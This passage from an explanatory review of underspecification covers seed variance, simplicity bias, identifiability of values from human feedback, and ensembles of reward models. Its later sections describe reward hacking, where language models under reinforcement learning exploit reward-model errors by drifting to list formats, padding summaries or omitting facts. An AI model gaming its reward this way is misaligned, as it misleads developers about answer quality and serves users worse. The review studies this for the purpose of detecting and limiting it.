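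Yang and Park's explanation for why models with poor maps can still learn the fine-tuning task is that ordinary fine-tuning lets a model rebuild its representation until it fits the examples, whether or not the result makes sense elsewhere. The models that generalised best were those whose weights had changed least, which supports this explanation. Yang and Park then fine-tuned all the models again with a penalty on changes to their representations. Models with poor maps could no longer fit the task so well, and accuracy within a group now ranged from 0.10 to 0.86. This accuracy also predicted accuracy on the mixed questions better, with a correlation of 0.67 instead of 0.51.

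If making a task harder to fit reveals which models have to be distorted to fit it, engineers might be able to use an ordinary test score to identify the training runs that will extrapolate well. This would be useful because they usually have no labelled examples of the new inputs. So far the evidence comes from one artificial task.

The recipients in the copying experiment reached only about 0.28, far below the 0.90 that true coordinates gave. The copying also had to continue during fine-tuning. When it stopped beforehand, the two recipients finished at 0.13 and 0.10. Although the representation clearly matters, the researchers couldn't say which of its properties does. Simple measurements of the maps' geometry hardly predicted which models would generalise. The best predictor was how well a simple linear formula could recover the answer to the new task from the pretrained network before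 any fine-tuning, but the top tenth of models by that measure included only seven of the best 15.

Yang and Park repeated the copying test on the PolyPythias described earlier, using the ten language models with 160 million weights and the ten with 410 million. They fine-tuned the models on facts about invented people, such as which city a person lives in and which country that city is in. They then asked the models which country a person lives in, for people the models had seen only the separate facts about.

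After ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy varied more across the ten larger models (0.30 to 0.54) than across the ten smaller ones (0.21 to 0.32). Copying a strong model's representation raised the worst smaller model from 0.22 to 0.40, while a control that only held the model to its own earlier representation reached 0.26 at the same layer. In the deeper layers of the larger models, copying the representation beat the control in 22 of 24 settings. Copying the strong model's behaviour again barely changed accuracy.

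The method worked only in the deep layers and with a light penalty. The researchers found these settings partly by trial and error, after an earlier attempt at middle layers with a stronger penalty failed. Nobody knows whether the outcome of pretraining depends as much on chance in the far larger models that companies now use.

### The bias towards simple functions

Networks retrained on the same data score well on held-out data and mostly make the same predictions, even though very many functions fit the training data. One explanation is that nearly all of these functions are very complicated, and training rarely produces the complicated ones.

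Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, tested this on a network small enough to count its functions. It takes seven yes-or-no inputs and gives one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions, and the network can express almost all of them. They set its weights at random up to ten billion times, without any training, and recorded which function the network computed each time.

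Some functions came up again and again, and these were all simple. If all functions were equally likely, the same one would practically never come up twice. The frequencies followed a formula which, extended to the functions too rare to observe, implies that the most likely function is about 10³⁹ times as likely as the least likely.

"Simple" here has a precise meaning. The Kolmogorov complexity K of a function is the length of the shortest computer program that produces its outputs. No general method can calculate it, so the researchers estimated it from how well a compression program shortens the list of outputs. A result from information theory then limits the probability P of getting a function f from random weights:

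P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where a and b depend on the network but not on the function. If a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the limit. The formula alone doesn't prove that networks favour simple functions, since it only says how rare the complex ones must be under certain conditions. The evidence that the bias exists comes from the counting.

Engineers train their networks instead of drawing weights at random, so Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues compared the two methods in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is gradient descent on small batches of examples. In their main experiment, they used 10,000 images of handwritten digits to train a network to tell odd digits from even ones. They repeated the training a million times from new starting weights, each time until the network made no errors on those images, and recorded how it labelled 100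 test images. There are about 10³⁰ ways to label 100 images as odd or even, but a few tens of them accounted for 90% of the training runs.

They also estimated which labellings would result from drawing weights at random and keeping only the draws that fit the training images. The same few labellings dominated, with similar probabilities. The bias therefore seems to come mainly from the architecture, in which simple functions take up far more of the space of possible weights than complex ones. The choice of optimiser makes a smaller difference.

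The bias has to be very strong to have this effect, because there are far more complex functions than simple ones. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If the probability of each one falls as 2^(−K), the two cancel and all levels of complexity are about equally likely. If it falls a little more slowly, as 2^(−0.9K), then functions with a complexity of 120 bits are together about a thousand times as likely as those with 20 bits.

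Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, found that in ordinary networks the bias toward simple functions roughly cancels the effect of there being far more complex functions. They then weakened the bias in one type of network by making its random starting weights larger. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but that was no longer enough to offset the number of complex ones, and the network did much worse on simple tasks. This is better evidence that the bias matters than the earlier observation that networks have it, because performance fell when the researchers weakened the bias.

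The networks in these experiments are small. The 2025 paper tries to explain why networks generalise at all. It does not address why one reasonably good network does better than another, and most differences between seeds are of this kind. It also suggests that much of the success of models like GPT-4 comes from further biases that arise during training.

### How a strong bias leaves room for a spread

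In their 2025 experiments on simplicity, Mingard and colleagues trained the seven-input network on 64 of its 128 possible inputs, starting from 1,000 random initializations. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set. The networks learned only a tiny fraction of these, with a strong bias towards simple ones, but they still learned many different functions.

The count of a "few tens" of functions in the digit experiment also depends on the small number of test images. The researchers treated two networks as the same function if they gave the same labels to 100 familiar images. If all the networks agreed on 95 of these and each of the other five could get either of two labels, there would be 2⁵, or 32, possible labellings. If the same proportion of 10,000 test images were uncertain, that would be 500 images, and practically every run would produce a different labelling. This example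 is invented, but Mingard and colleagues did find that errors on different images were nearly independent, as Jordan later found for CIFAR-10. Two networks that match on all 100 digits might also disagree about digits in unfamiliar handwriting, which the experiment didn't include.

The bias can explain why retrained models agree on most familiar inputs, but it doesn't imply that they agree on new ones. They will disagree on new inputs if two or more rules are about equally easy for the network to learn and work equally well in training, but give different answers elsewhere. The overlap and constituent rules in the BERT experiment may be an example, since both are far simpler than English grammar.

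*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes a cleaner example, in which 270 small Transformers were trained to recognise valid sequences of brackets. The training examples fit two rules, one requiring brackets to be properly nested and the other requiring only equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. On new sequences where the rules gave different answers, some one-layer models counted brackets and the rest mostly went by the first symbol. Two-layer models were the most likely to learn nesting, and none of them followed the counting rule perfectly. The number of layers thus narrowed the possible rules to a few, and other details of the training run determined which one a model learned. At least one of those details, a penalty on large weights, was a deliberate choice.

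Language models show a milder version of this pattern. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) tested 34 points of grammar in models trained from three seeds under 96 training conditions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.02, but one case in ten had a gap of 0.16 or more. The gaps tended to be larger for grammar that the models had learned less well, partly because models that are nearly always right have little room to differ.

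A stronger bias towards simplicity would probably make runs agree more often, but it might not make them right. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that when a problem has resisted solution for a long time, a simple solution that does well on held-out data is probably a shortcut. *Solomonoff induction* (2026), a philosophical discussion of this research, points out that every learning method depends on restrictive assumptions, including a bias towards simplicity. That bias helps when the truth is simple in the same sense. The simplest rule that fits nearly all of MNLI may well be to infer entailment from overlapping words, and all 100 copies of BERT did almost that on passive sentences.

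## How much can human feedback reveal about choices it never covered?

Human feedback shows how people weigh one quality against another only if some of the options they judge have one quality without the other. People's behavior has a similar limit as evidence, and is harder to interpret because people sometimes make mistakes. Well-chosen questions can remove much of the ambiguity if people have answers to them.

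### From comparisons to scores

Chatbot developers often show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better, since comparing answers is easier than writing an ideal one. They use these choices to train a reward model, which gives every answer a score, and then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores.

Most reward models rely on a formula that Bradley and Terry proposed in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a person preferring A to B is

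P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If the scores are equal, people choose each answer half the time. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's share to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons can identify only differences between scores. Adding ten to every score would not change any prediction.

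Suppose the two features in the earlier model are honesty and tact, and a reward model scores each answer as w₁ × honesty + w₂ × tact. Every answer in the feedback has either both qualities or neither. Depending on the starting weights, training may end at (1.8, 0.2), (0.2, 1.8) or (1, 1), all of which fit the feedback equally well.

| Choice | (1.8, 0.2) | (0.2, 1.8) | (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
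| Honest and tactful, over neither | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Honest but tactless, over tactful but dishonest | 83% | 17% | 50% |

Asking people to choose between a blunt truth and a kind lie would distinguish the first two sets of weights. A vote for the blunt truth is about five times as likely under the first set as under the second. If four of five people chose it, the evidence would favour the first set by about 120 to 1.

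But somebody has to think of the question, which is easy when there are only two features and both have names. It is harder for a reward model, which usually takes its features from a language model. Those features number in the thousands and have no names. LLaMA 7B has 4,096 of them.

### Gaps in the comparisons

*Learning Mixtures of Random Utility Models with Features from Incomplete Preferences* (2020) proves that, in general, the weights are identifiable only if the differences between the compared options cover every independent direction in the feature space. In the example, every difference is a multiple of (1, 1), so the comparisons cover only one of the two directions.

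Feedback may also never compare one subject with another. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that learned scores are comparable only between items or features connected by similar comparisons in the training data. If people compare poems only with poems and recipes only with recipes, a developer could add ten to every recipe's score without changing how well the reward model fits the feedback. The model would then score almost any recipe above almost any poem.

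Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that if scores of this kind can express people's preferences, then fitting the Bradley–Terry model to unlimited data recovers the true probabilities for the pairs that people compare. The guarantee doesn't extend to other pairs.

In practice, two qualities rarely coincide perfectly, so feedback usually contains at least weak evidence about how much each one matters. Pukdee and colleagues measure the strength of this evidence with a quantity they call connectivity. For a model that adds up weighted features, it depends on how much the compared options vary in the direction where they vary least. It is zero in the example of honesty and tact. If a few answers in the feedback were honest but tactless, it would be slightly above zero, and enough comparisons would determine both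 weights. But their bound on the error is inversely proportional to connectivity, so this could take a very large number of comparisons.

They also calculated connectivity for four public collections of comparisons, relative to a test of general requests. The two collections that focus on safety had the lowest connectivity and produced the least accurate reward models, at 74% and 75%, compared with 78% and 82% for the others. Four collections are too few to establish much, and the answers counted as correct came from another reward model.

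### Rewards that explain the same behaviour

People's actions also reveal what they want. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer from observed behaviour a person's reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or action. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) described all the reward functions for which a given behaviour is optimal, and found that there are usually a great many.

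Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the theorem for an environment with a finite number of states. R lists the reward in each state. The matrix P_a holds the chances of moving from each state to each other one under action a, and P_π holds the same chances under the observed behaviour. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The behaviour is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

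(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the long-run value of each state for someone who keeps acting as observed. The condition therefore means that switching to another action never leads, on average, to better states. A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies it, because a person who cares about nothing has no reason to behave differently. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that makes the observed behaviour look most clearly better than the alternatives. This gives a single answer, but the behaviour itself doesn't favour that reward over the others that satisfy the condition.

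Amin and Singh propose watching the person in several environments. Some ambiguity about the person's rewards never matters, because doubling all rewards or adding a constant to them doesn't change what anybody should do. The learner can remove the rest if it may choose the environments.

In an invented example, a person likes tea best, water least and coffee somewhere in between, with tea worth 1 and water worth 0. The learner offers a choice between coffee and a gamble with an even chance of tea or water. If the person takes the gamble, coffee is worth less than 0.5, and the next gamble can have a lower chance of tea. Each choice halves the range of possible values for coffee, so ten choices leave a range about a thousandth wide. Amin and Singh prove that a similarly small number of environments is enough in general, except that no experiment can rule out the zero reward.

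Their proof assumes that the person always acts optimally. Later results allow some randomness, with a fixed formula making better actions more likely than worse ones. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch) shows that observing such a person in two sufficiently different environments can determine the reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion for several people who share the same reward but face different environments. It also acknowledges that real people don't follow the formula.

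### When ambiguity is harmless

A learner doesn't always need the true reward function. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues call an ambiguity tolerable for a given use if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in that use. They also work out what several kinds of data leave undetermined about the reward function, even in unlimited amounts.

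| What the learner observes | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | Any change in the rewards that keeps the best actions the same |
| Behaviour with random errors | When rewards arrive, and how they are divided among an action's possible outcomes |
| Comparisons without errors | At least the scale of the rewards, and in some environments everything except their order and sign |
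| Comparisons with random errors | Only the rewards of events that are impossible in the environment |

The last two rows refer to comparisons between stretches of behaviour of any length, and both leave the rewards of impossible events open. "Random errors" here means errors that become rarer as the difference in value grows, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The learner can use these errors to work out how much better one option is. Someone who never errs always chooses the better option, whether it is slightly or far better. But if someone chooses it 73% of the time, the learner can calculate under that model that its value is one point higher.

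Ambiguity about the timing of rewards is usually harmless. A builder who gets a deposit and then a smaller final payment has the same reasons to finish as one who gets the whole sum at the end. Most of the ambiguities that Skalse and colleagues studied don't affect which behaviour is best in the same environment. Error-free comparisons are an exception because they show which outcome is better but not by how much, and deciding whether a risk is worth taking requires knowing both.

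A change of environment can make a harmless ambiguity serious. Suppose an action leads to outcome X or outcome Y with equal probability. A reward function that assigns 1 to each outcome averages 1, and so does one that assigns 3 to X and −1 to Y, so a person's behaviour may be the same under both. If Y then becomes nine times as likely as X, the first function still averages 1, but the second averages −0.6.

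Skalse and colleagues prove a much stronger version. When behaviour in one environment is the only evidence, then for any average value, some reward function fits that behaviour perfectly and gives the action that value in an environment where the chances of its outcomes have changed. This requires a reward that can depend on the outcome as well as the action. Comparisons with random errors avoid the problem for outcomes that were already possible, but they don't determine the reward of outcomes possible only in the new environment.

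These results assume unlimited data, which no developer has. They also assume that the learner correctly models the errors people make, which is probably the harder condition to meet.

### Values or mistakes?

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style account, points out that people who compare answers may reward confidence even when an answer is wrong. They may value confidence itself, or they may value accuracy and take confidence as a sign of it. The comparisons can be the same in both cases, but a developer who wants to give people what they value should keep the reward for confidence in the first case and remove it in the second.

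Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turn this difficulty into a general argument. They describe a person as a pair (p, R). The reward function R is what the person wants, and the planner p is everything that turns those wants into behaviour, including biases and errors. The learner observes only the resulting behaviour, p(R).

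Even if a learner already knows what a person would do in every situation, any reward function fits, because there is always some planner, or way of choosing actions based on rewards, that turns it into the observed behaviour. For example, a man who buys a lottery ticket every week might enjoy playing, or he might only want money and overestimate his chance of winning.

| What he wants | How he pursues it |
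|---|---|
| Money | Sensibly on the whole, but he overestimates his chances |
| Nothing | He acts as he does whatever he wants |
| To do exactly what he does at each moment | Perfectly |
| To avoid everything he does | He always does the opposite of what he wants |
| To lose money | He plans as in the first row, but for the opposite of what he wants |

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations doesn't select the first row, even though most people would find it by far the most plausible. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, or program length. Applying p to R reproduces the behaviour, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The second, third and fourth rows add only a few instructions to a description of the behaviour, so they are close to the simplest explanations possible. The last row only adds two minus signs to the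 first, so it is almost exactly as simple.

The sensible explanation is probably more complex, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects the person in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture this and support it with examples. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A good account of the buyers would have to include such details and separate them from what the buyers wanted.

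The rest of the argument depends on the programming language used to measure simplicity. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair has the shortest possible name, much as Goodman's "grue" is a basic word for people who grew up with it. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by assuming that a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign, have short programs, which seems fair.

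Watching the person in more environments doesn't help here, because the learner already knows the behaviour in all of them. Amin and Singh could get further because they assumed that the person acts optimally, which fixed the planner in advance. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption normative, meaning that it concerns what people want or what counts as a mistake and can't come from observation alone.

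They leave open the possibility of learning values. People often agree about what someone wants and where that person goes wrong, so they must share some assumptions that a learner could be given. Earlier researchers had written particular errors into the planner, such as giving too much weight to the near future, and inferred them together with the person's preferences. Others let the learner adjust the planner but kept it close to one that makes only random errors.

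Anyone who uses the Bradley–Terry model also makes a normative assumption that people tend to choose what they value more and that their errors are random. This excludes the last row of the lottery table, so a reward model is unlikely to learn human values with the sign reversed. But it also makes the model treat every systematic mistake as a value. If confident answers mislead raters, the reward model will score confidence highly, and more comparisons by the same raters will reinforce this.

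### Finding the questions to ask

If the ambiguity comes from gaps in the data, a developer can look for cases where models that fit the data equally well disagree, and ask people about those cases. Retraining with new seeds can miss them because the runs often share a bias. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, instead train models to disagree.

The DivDis method needs labelled examples from the familiar source and unlabelled ones from the new source. Suppose the labelled photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand. DivDis trains a single network with two or more output layers, called heads, and each head learns to label these photographs correctly. On the unlabelled photographs, training also penalises statistical dependence between the heads' answers. One head may then learn to recognise the animal and another the background.

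Independent answers encourage the heads to use different features. Rewarding disagreement alone wouldn't have this effect, because a head could always give the opposite answer to the first while using the same feature.

In the second stage, the program finds the unlabelled photographs on which the heads differ most, and a person labels a few of them. A photograph of a cow in the desert would be ideal. The head that classifies the most of these labelled photographs correctly becomes the final model.

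Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on photographs of land birds and water birds, after removing every training picture in which the bird didn't match the background. They measured accuracy on the group with the worst results, such as water birds on land. Two ordinary networks combined reached 35%. Using the extra labels to choose the better of the two raised accuracy only to 36%, apparently because both had learned to rely on the background. DivDis reached 82%. In tests of this kind, it did better with four labels from the new source than two other methods did with 128.

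It also did well on Camelyon17, the tumour images on which accuracy at a new hospital had varied widely. It reached 90% accuracy at such a hospital, compared with 87% for the best of five other methods. But on a set of celebrity portraits, it reached only 55% for the group it classified least accurately, while another method, whose settings had been chosen using group labels, reached 81% on the same measure.

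A related method from 2021 looks for varied solutions by making the models respond to different changes in the input, but Lee and colleagues' version of it reached only 33% accuracy on the bird test. Another method, published at about the same time as DivDis, trains the models one after another, each to differ from the earlier ones on new data.

The same idea would suit a reward model. Developers could train several heads to predict people's comparisons but differ on new pairs of answers, then ask people about the pairs on which the heads disagree. In the example of honesty and tact, this could turn up the choice between the blunt truth and the kind lie even if nobody had thought of it. It would work only if the new pairs included such a choice. If every unlabelled answer were either both honest and tactful or neither, training would not push one head to track honesty and another to track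 tact.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for learning a reward from an expert's behaviour by choosing the environments in which to observe the expert. The method starts with expert demonstrations from each available environment. It then repeatedly selects the environment where another demonstration would reveal most about the parts of the reward that matter there and are still uncertain. A robotics laboratory could vary the environment by changing the weight of an object or the friction of a surface, which costs much less than another demonstration by a skilled operator. In the paper's experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn a reward that worked equally well across environments.

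Their guarantees assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features known in advance, so the learner can't discover a value that nobody listed. They also assume that the expert's errors are random and of a known size. If the expert's errors are different, the guarantees still hold, but with an extra error proportional to how far the expert falls short of the assumed behaviour.

### Questions without a settled answer

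DivDis depends on there being a correct label that doesn't vary with who gives it, as there is for a photograph of a cow in the desert. But the answer to a question about values may depend on how and when somebody asks. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of the questions changed how people described their own values. In another study, some people changed their minds about which choice in a gambling puzzle was rational after hearing an argument for the other side. If a developer used such answers to choose between two heads, the choice could depend on the order of the questions.

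Suppose half of the answers favour a blunt truth and half favour a kind lie. Everybody may be indifferent, people may be split into two camps with firm and opposite views, or each person's answer may change with the wording of the question. The Bradley–Terry model gives the two options equal scores in all three cases.

Asking more people to compare pairs of answers may not reveal how views differ among them. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that pooled comparisons can't identify the mixture of views in a population. In one invented population, half the people rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. In another, all six possible orders are equally common. Every comparison splits evenly in both populations, but B is the top choice of nobody in the first and of a third of the people in the second. Developers could tell the two apart by asking each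 person to rank all three answers.

Even when each person's full ranking is known, somebody has to decide how to combine the rankings. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) stresses that a score fitted to many people's comparisons reflects a rule for combining their views and is not a neutral "human preference". *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) identifies the Bradley–Terry model's rule as equivalent to the Borda count, which ranks options by how often they win across all comparisons.

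Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and that they compare every pair equally often. A beats each of the others 60% of the time. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, so B wins more often overall. The fitted model therefore gives B the highest score and predicts that most people prefer it to A, although 60% prefer A. Without C, the model fitted to the same people's choices would have scored A highest.

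## Do reward models trained on the same comparisons agree on new answers?

Reward models trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds have nearly equal held-out accuracy, but they often disagree about which of several new answers is best. A developer can measure this disagreement and be cautious about the disputed scores. The models also make some of the same mistakes, which comparing them can't reveal.

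### Selecting answers by score

Developers use a reward model in two main ways. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n answers to a prompt and a program keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, an optimiser adjusts the language model's weights so that its answers score higher. Both methods favour answers that the reward model overrates as well as good ones. They also tend to produce answers unlike the ones people compared, such as a summary twice as long as any in the comparison data.

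If the score rises because of the reward model's errors while the answers get no better, researchers call it reward hacking. To limit it, developers usually penalise the language model for moving away from its original version. They train it to maximise

average score − λ × KL divergence from the original model,

so a smaller λ lets the model move further.

### Twenty-five reward models for each task

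*Helping or Herding?* (2023), by Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues including D'Amour and Heller, is the most direct test of underspecification in learned preferences. The researchers pretrained T5, a Google language model, five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion weights. Each run used a different random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of web text the model learned from. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

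One task used human comparisons of Reddit post summaries, and another used human comparisons of a chat assistant's replies. In the third, the reward models learned to judge whether a news summary was consistent with its article.

The largest models averaged 71.4% held-out accuracy on the Reddit summaries, 69.2% on the assistant's replies and 91.3% on the third task. The standard deviation across the 25 models was at most 0.8 points on each task. The researchers then had the models choose the best of several new answers written by a language model. The table shows how often two of the largest models chose the same answer.

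| Task | Answers to choose from | Same pretraining run | Different pretraining runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 2 | 86% | 78% |
| Reddit summaries | 16 | 57% | 40% |
| Reddit summaries | 64 | 43% | 26% |
| Assistant replies | 2 | 86% | 81% |
| Assistant replies | 16 | 55% | 44% |
| Assistant replies | 32 | 47% | 35% |

If the top few of 64 answers are about equally good, it matters little that reward models pick different ones, so a more informative test is how other reward models score the chosen answer. For the Reddit summaries, choosing from 64 candidates raised the average score by 2.21 points when scored with the same model used to choose. The gain was 1.96 points when scored with models from the same pretraining run and 1.68 points, about three quarters of the original gain, with models from other runs. For the smallest models, the gain measured with models from other runs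 was 80% of the original, so greater size did not increase this share.

Some shortfall is inevitable, because the answer a reward model scores highest is often one it happens to overrate, much as Jordan's top-scoring image classifiers had mostly been lucky. But the shortfall was smaller on models from the same pretraining run than on models from other runs, evidently because models that shared a run overrated some of the same answers, which chance in fine-tuning doesn't explain.

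The reward models disagreed more about new summaries as reinforcement learning progressed. Every 2,000 training steps, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five new summaries of each post and compared how the reward models ranked them. The disagreement grew especially with a small λ, and it was greater between reward models from different pretraining runs than between those that shared one.

### Averaging the scores

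If reward models overrate different answers, averaging their scores should cancel some of the errors. The scores first need a common zero point, which comparisons alone don't determine. Eisenstein and colleagues set this zero point by adding a small training penalty that keeps the scores of each compared pair centred near zero.

They built groups of five reward models, called ensembles, in which the models came from either the same pretraining run or five different ones. They then used a larger reward model to measure how often the answer with the highest average score from the ensemble beat an answer from the original language model.

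| Task | Single reward model | Five from one pretraining run | Five from separate pretraining runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, best of 64 | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Assistant replies, best of 32 | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

The judge was trained on the same comparisons, so it might share the ensembles' errors. The researchers repeated the evaluation with PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on those comparisons. It also rated ensembles above single models on both tasks, but separate pretraining had a significant advantage only on the Reddit summaries.

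Separate pretraining probably helps because reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model start with the same internal representations and so make similar errors on unfamiliar answers. This fits the BERT results, where much of the variation between fine-tuned copies came from the pretraining seed. Separate pretraining is also expensive, and most developers can only repeat fine-tuning.

The benefit is clearest in reinforcement learning with the smallest reward models. These are the larger judge's average scores for the Reddit summaries:

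| λ | Single reward model | Five from one pretraining run | Five from separate pretraining runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.97 | −0.96 | −0.96 |
| 0.1 | −0.40 | −0.39 | −0.37 |
| 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.46 | −0.34 |
| 0.01 | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |

Relaxing the penalty improves the summaries at first, then makes them worse as the language model exploits errors in the reward models' scores. Pretraining the reward models separately delays and reduces the decline but doesn't prevent it. With the largest reward models, this judge's scores kept rising as the penalty weight λ fell. PaLM 2's judgments showed more reward hacking, with win rates falling as the language model moved further from its original version.

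### More cautious ways to combine scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) report a more optimistic result in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human raters, so they could compute the "true" score of any answer. They then trained ensembles of five smaller reward models on its preferences that differed only in their fine-tuning seed. In some experiments they reversed 25% of the preferences, because human raters typically agree only 60% to 75% of the time.

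They compared three rules for combining the five scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. An invented example shows how the rules differ.

| Answer | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 5, 5, 5, −1, −1 | 2.6 | −1 | −1.7 |
| C | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The average selects B over A, while the two cautious rules select A over B. All three rules select C, whether C is excellent or all five models score it too high.

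Coste and colleagues let the ensembles choose from up to 12,500 answers. When 25% of the preferences were reversed, averaging eventually led to worse choices, but the cautious rules did not. Ensembles improved the final true score by up to about 30% with clean preferences and 75% with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules needed only a small penalty (λ = 0.01) to prevent reward hacking. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

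Eisenstein and colleagues used real human comparisons and found that taking the lowest score was generally no better than averaging, and that reward hacking persisted. The simulated preferences came from a network much like the ones trained on them. This similarity may have made the errors easier to remove, but neither study tested this.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, also found that reward models vary with the random seed. They trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, and the ten gave widely different scores to one correct answer about who created Superman. All ten used the same frozen pretrained model and differed only in the layers added on top, so the experiment doesn't measure variation from pretraining.

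Banerjee and colleagues propose a stronger penalty for moving towards answers on which the reward models disagree. In a simulation with three possible answers, the penalty cut the chance of ending up worse than the starting model from 39% to 0.15%. But the simulation assumes that each score is the true value plus an independent error that averages zero, which excludes shared mistakes.

### Mistakes that all the models make

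Eisenstein and colleagues found five kinds of reward hacking that their ensembles did not prevent during reinforcement learning. In the assistant task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies in the comparison data were in list format. After training, the share rose to about 50% when the ensemble supplied the reward, and also when any of three of its five members supplied it alone. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied passages twice as long from the original. News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary with little information is unlikely to contradict the article.

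The lists are the most interesting case for underspecification. They were equally common in preferred and rejected replies, which suggests that the feedback contained little evidence for or against them. Several reward models still favoured them, so the preference probably came from something the models had in common. In the summaries, by contrast, people slightly preferred longer texts, and training greatly exaggerated that preference.

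Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles usefully flag answers near the boundary between good and bad, but flag too few of those far from the training data. Reinforcement learning can move a language model toward answers on which all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

Adding more seeds would not solve this. Let r̄ be the average score over all the training runs the pipeline could produce. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that the gap in results between optimising the average score of n independently trained reward models and optimising r̄ shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. A large enough ensemble therefore removes the problem if r̄ matches what people want, but it will still overrate lists if r̄ does.

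### Leanings inherited from the base model

One source of shared errors is the base model, the pretrained model from which developers build a reward model. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compared how ten leading reward models scored every possible one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Two reward models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data, but the one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while the one built on Meta's Llama gave them to versions of "Freedom". The choice of base model accounted for about 27% of the variance in how much the ten models' word rankings differed.

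*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, used lists of words that psychologists associate with agency (such as "success" and "freedom") or communion (such as "love" and "friendship"). Across 27 wordings of the question about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized, and both kinds of model still put more communion words than agency words among their ten best answers.

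These reward models differed in more than their base model, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from Llama and Gemma, using identical preference data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed for about the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. With a second dataset, they needed roughly 100,000 comparisons to remove most of the gap. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen leaned even more towards communion than Gemma's, and its gap with Llama's remained after the largest amount of data they tried.

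The leanings were already present before any reward training. Llama and Gemma assigned different probabilities to the two groups of words, in both their pretrained and instruction-tuned versions. By one measure, the gap between "Freedom" and "Love" generally grew with model size, up to 70 billion weights for Llama and 27 billion for Gemma.

One-word answers are a narrow test, and these experiments don't show how much the leaning would affect a chatbot's advice. Llama and Gemma also differ in much more than a seed, including their pretraining data and architecture. Still, the result suggests that retraining from the same base model can miss underspecification. A developer who fine-tuned twenty reward models from Llama would probably find the same leaning in all of them and might mistake it for a preference people had expressed in the feedback. Training another from Gemma would show that the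 same feedback is also compatible with a different leaning.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

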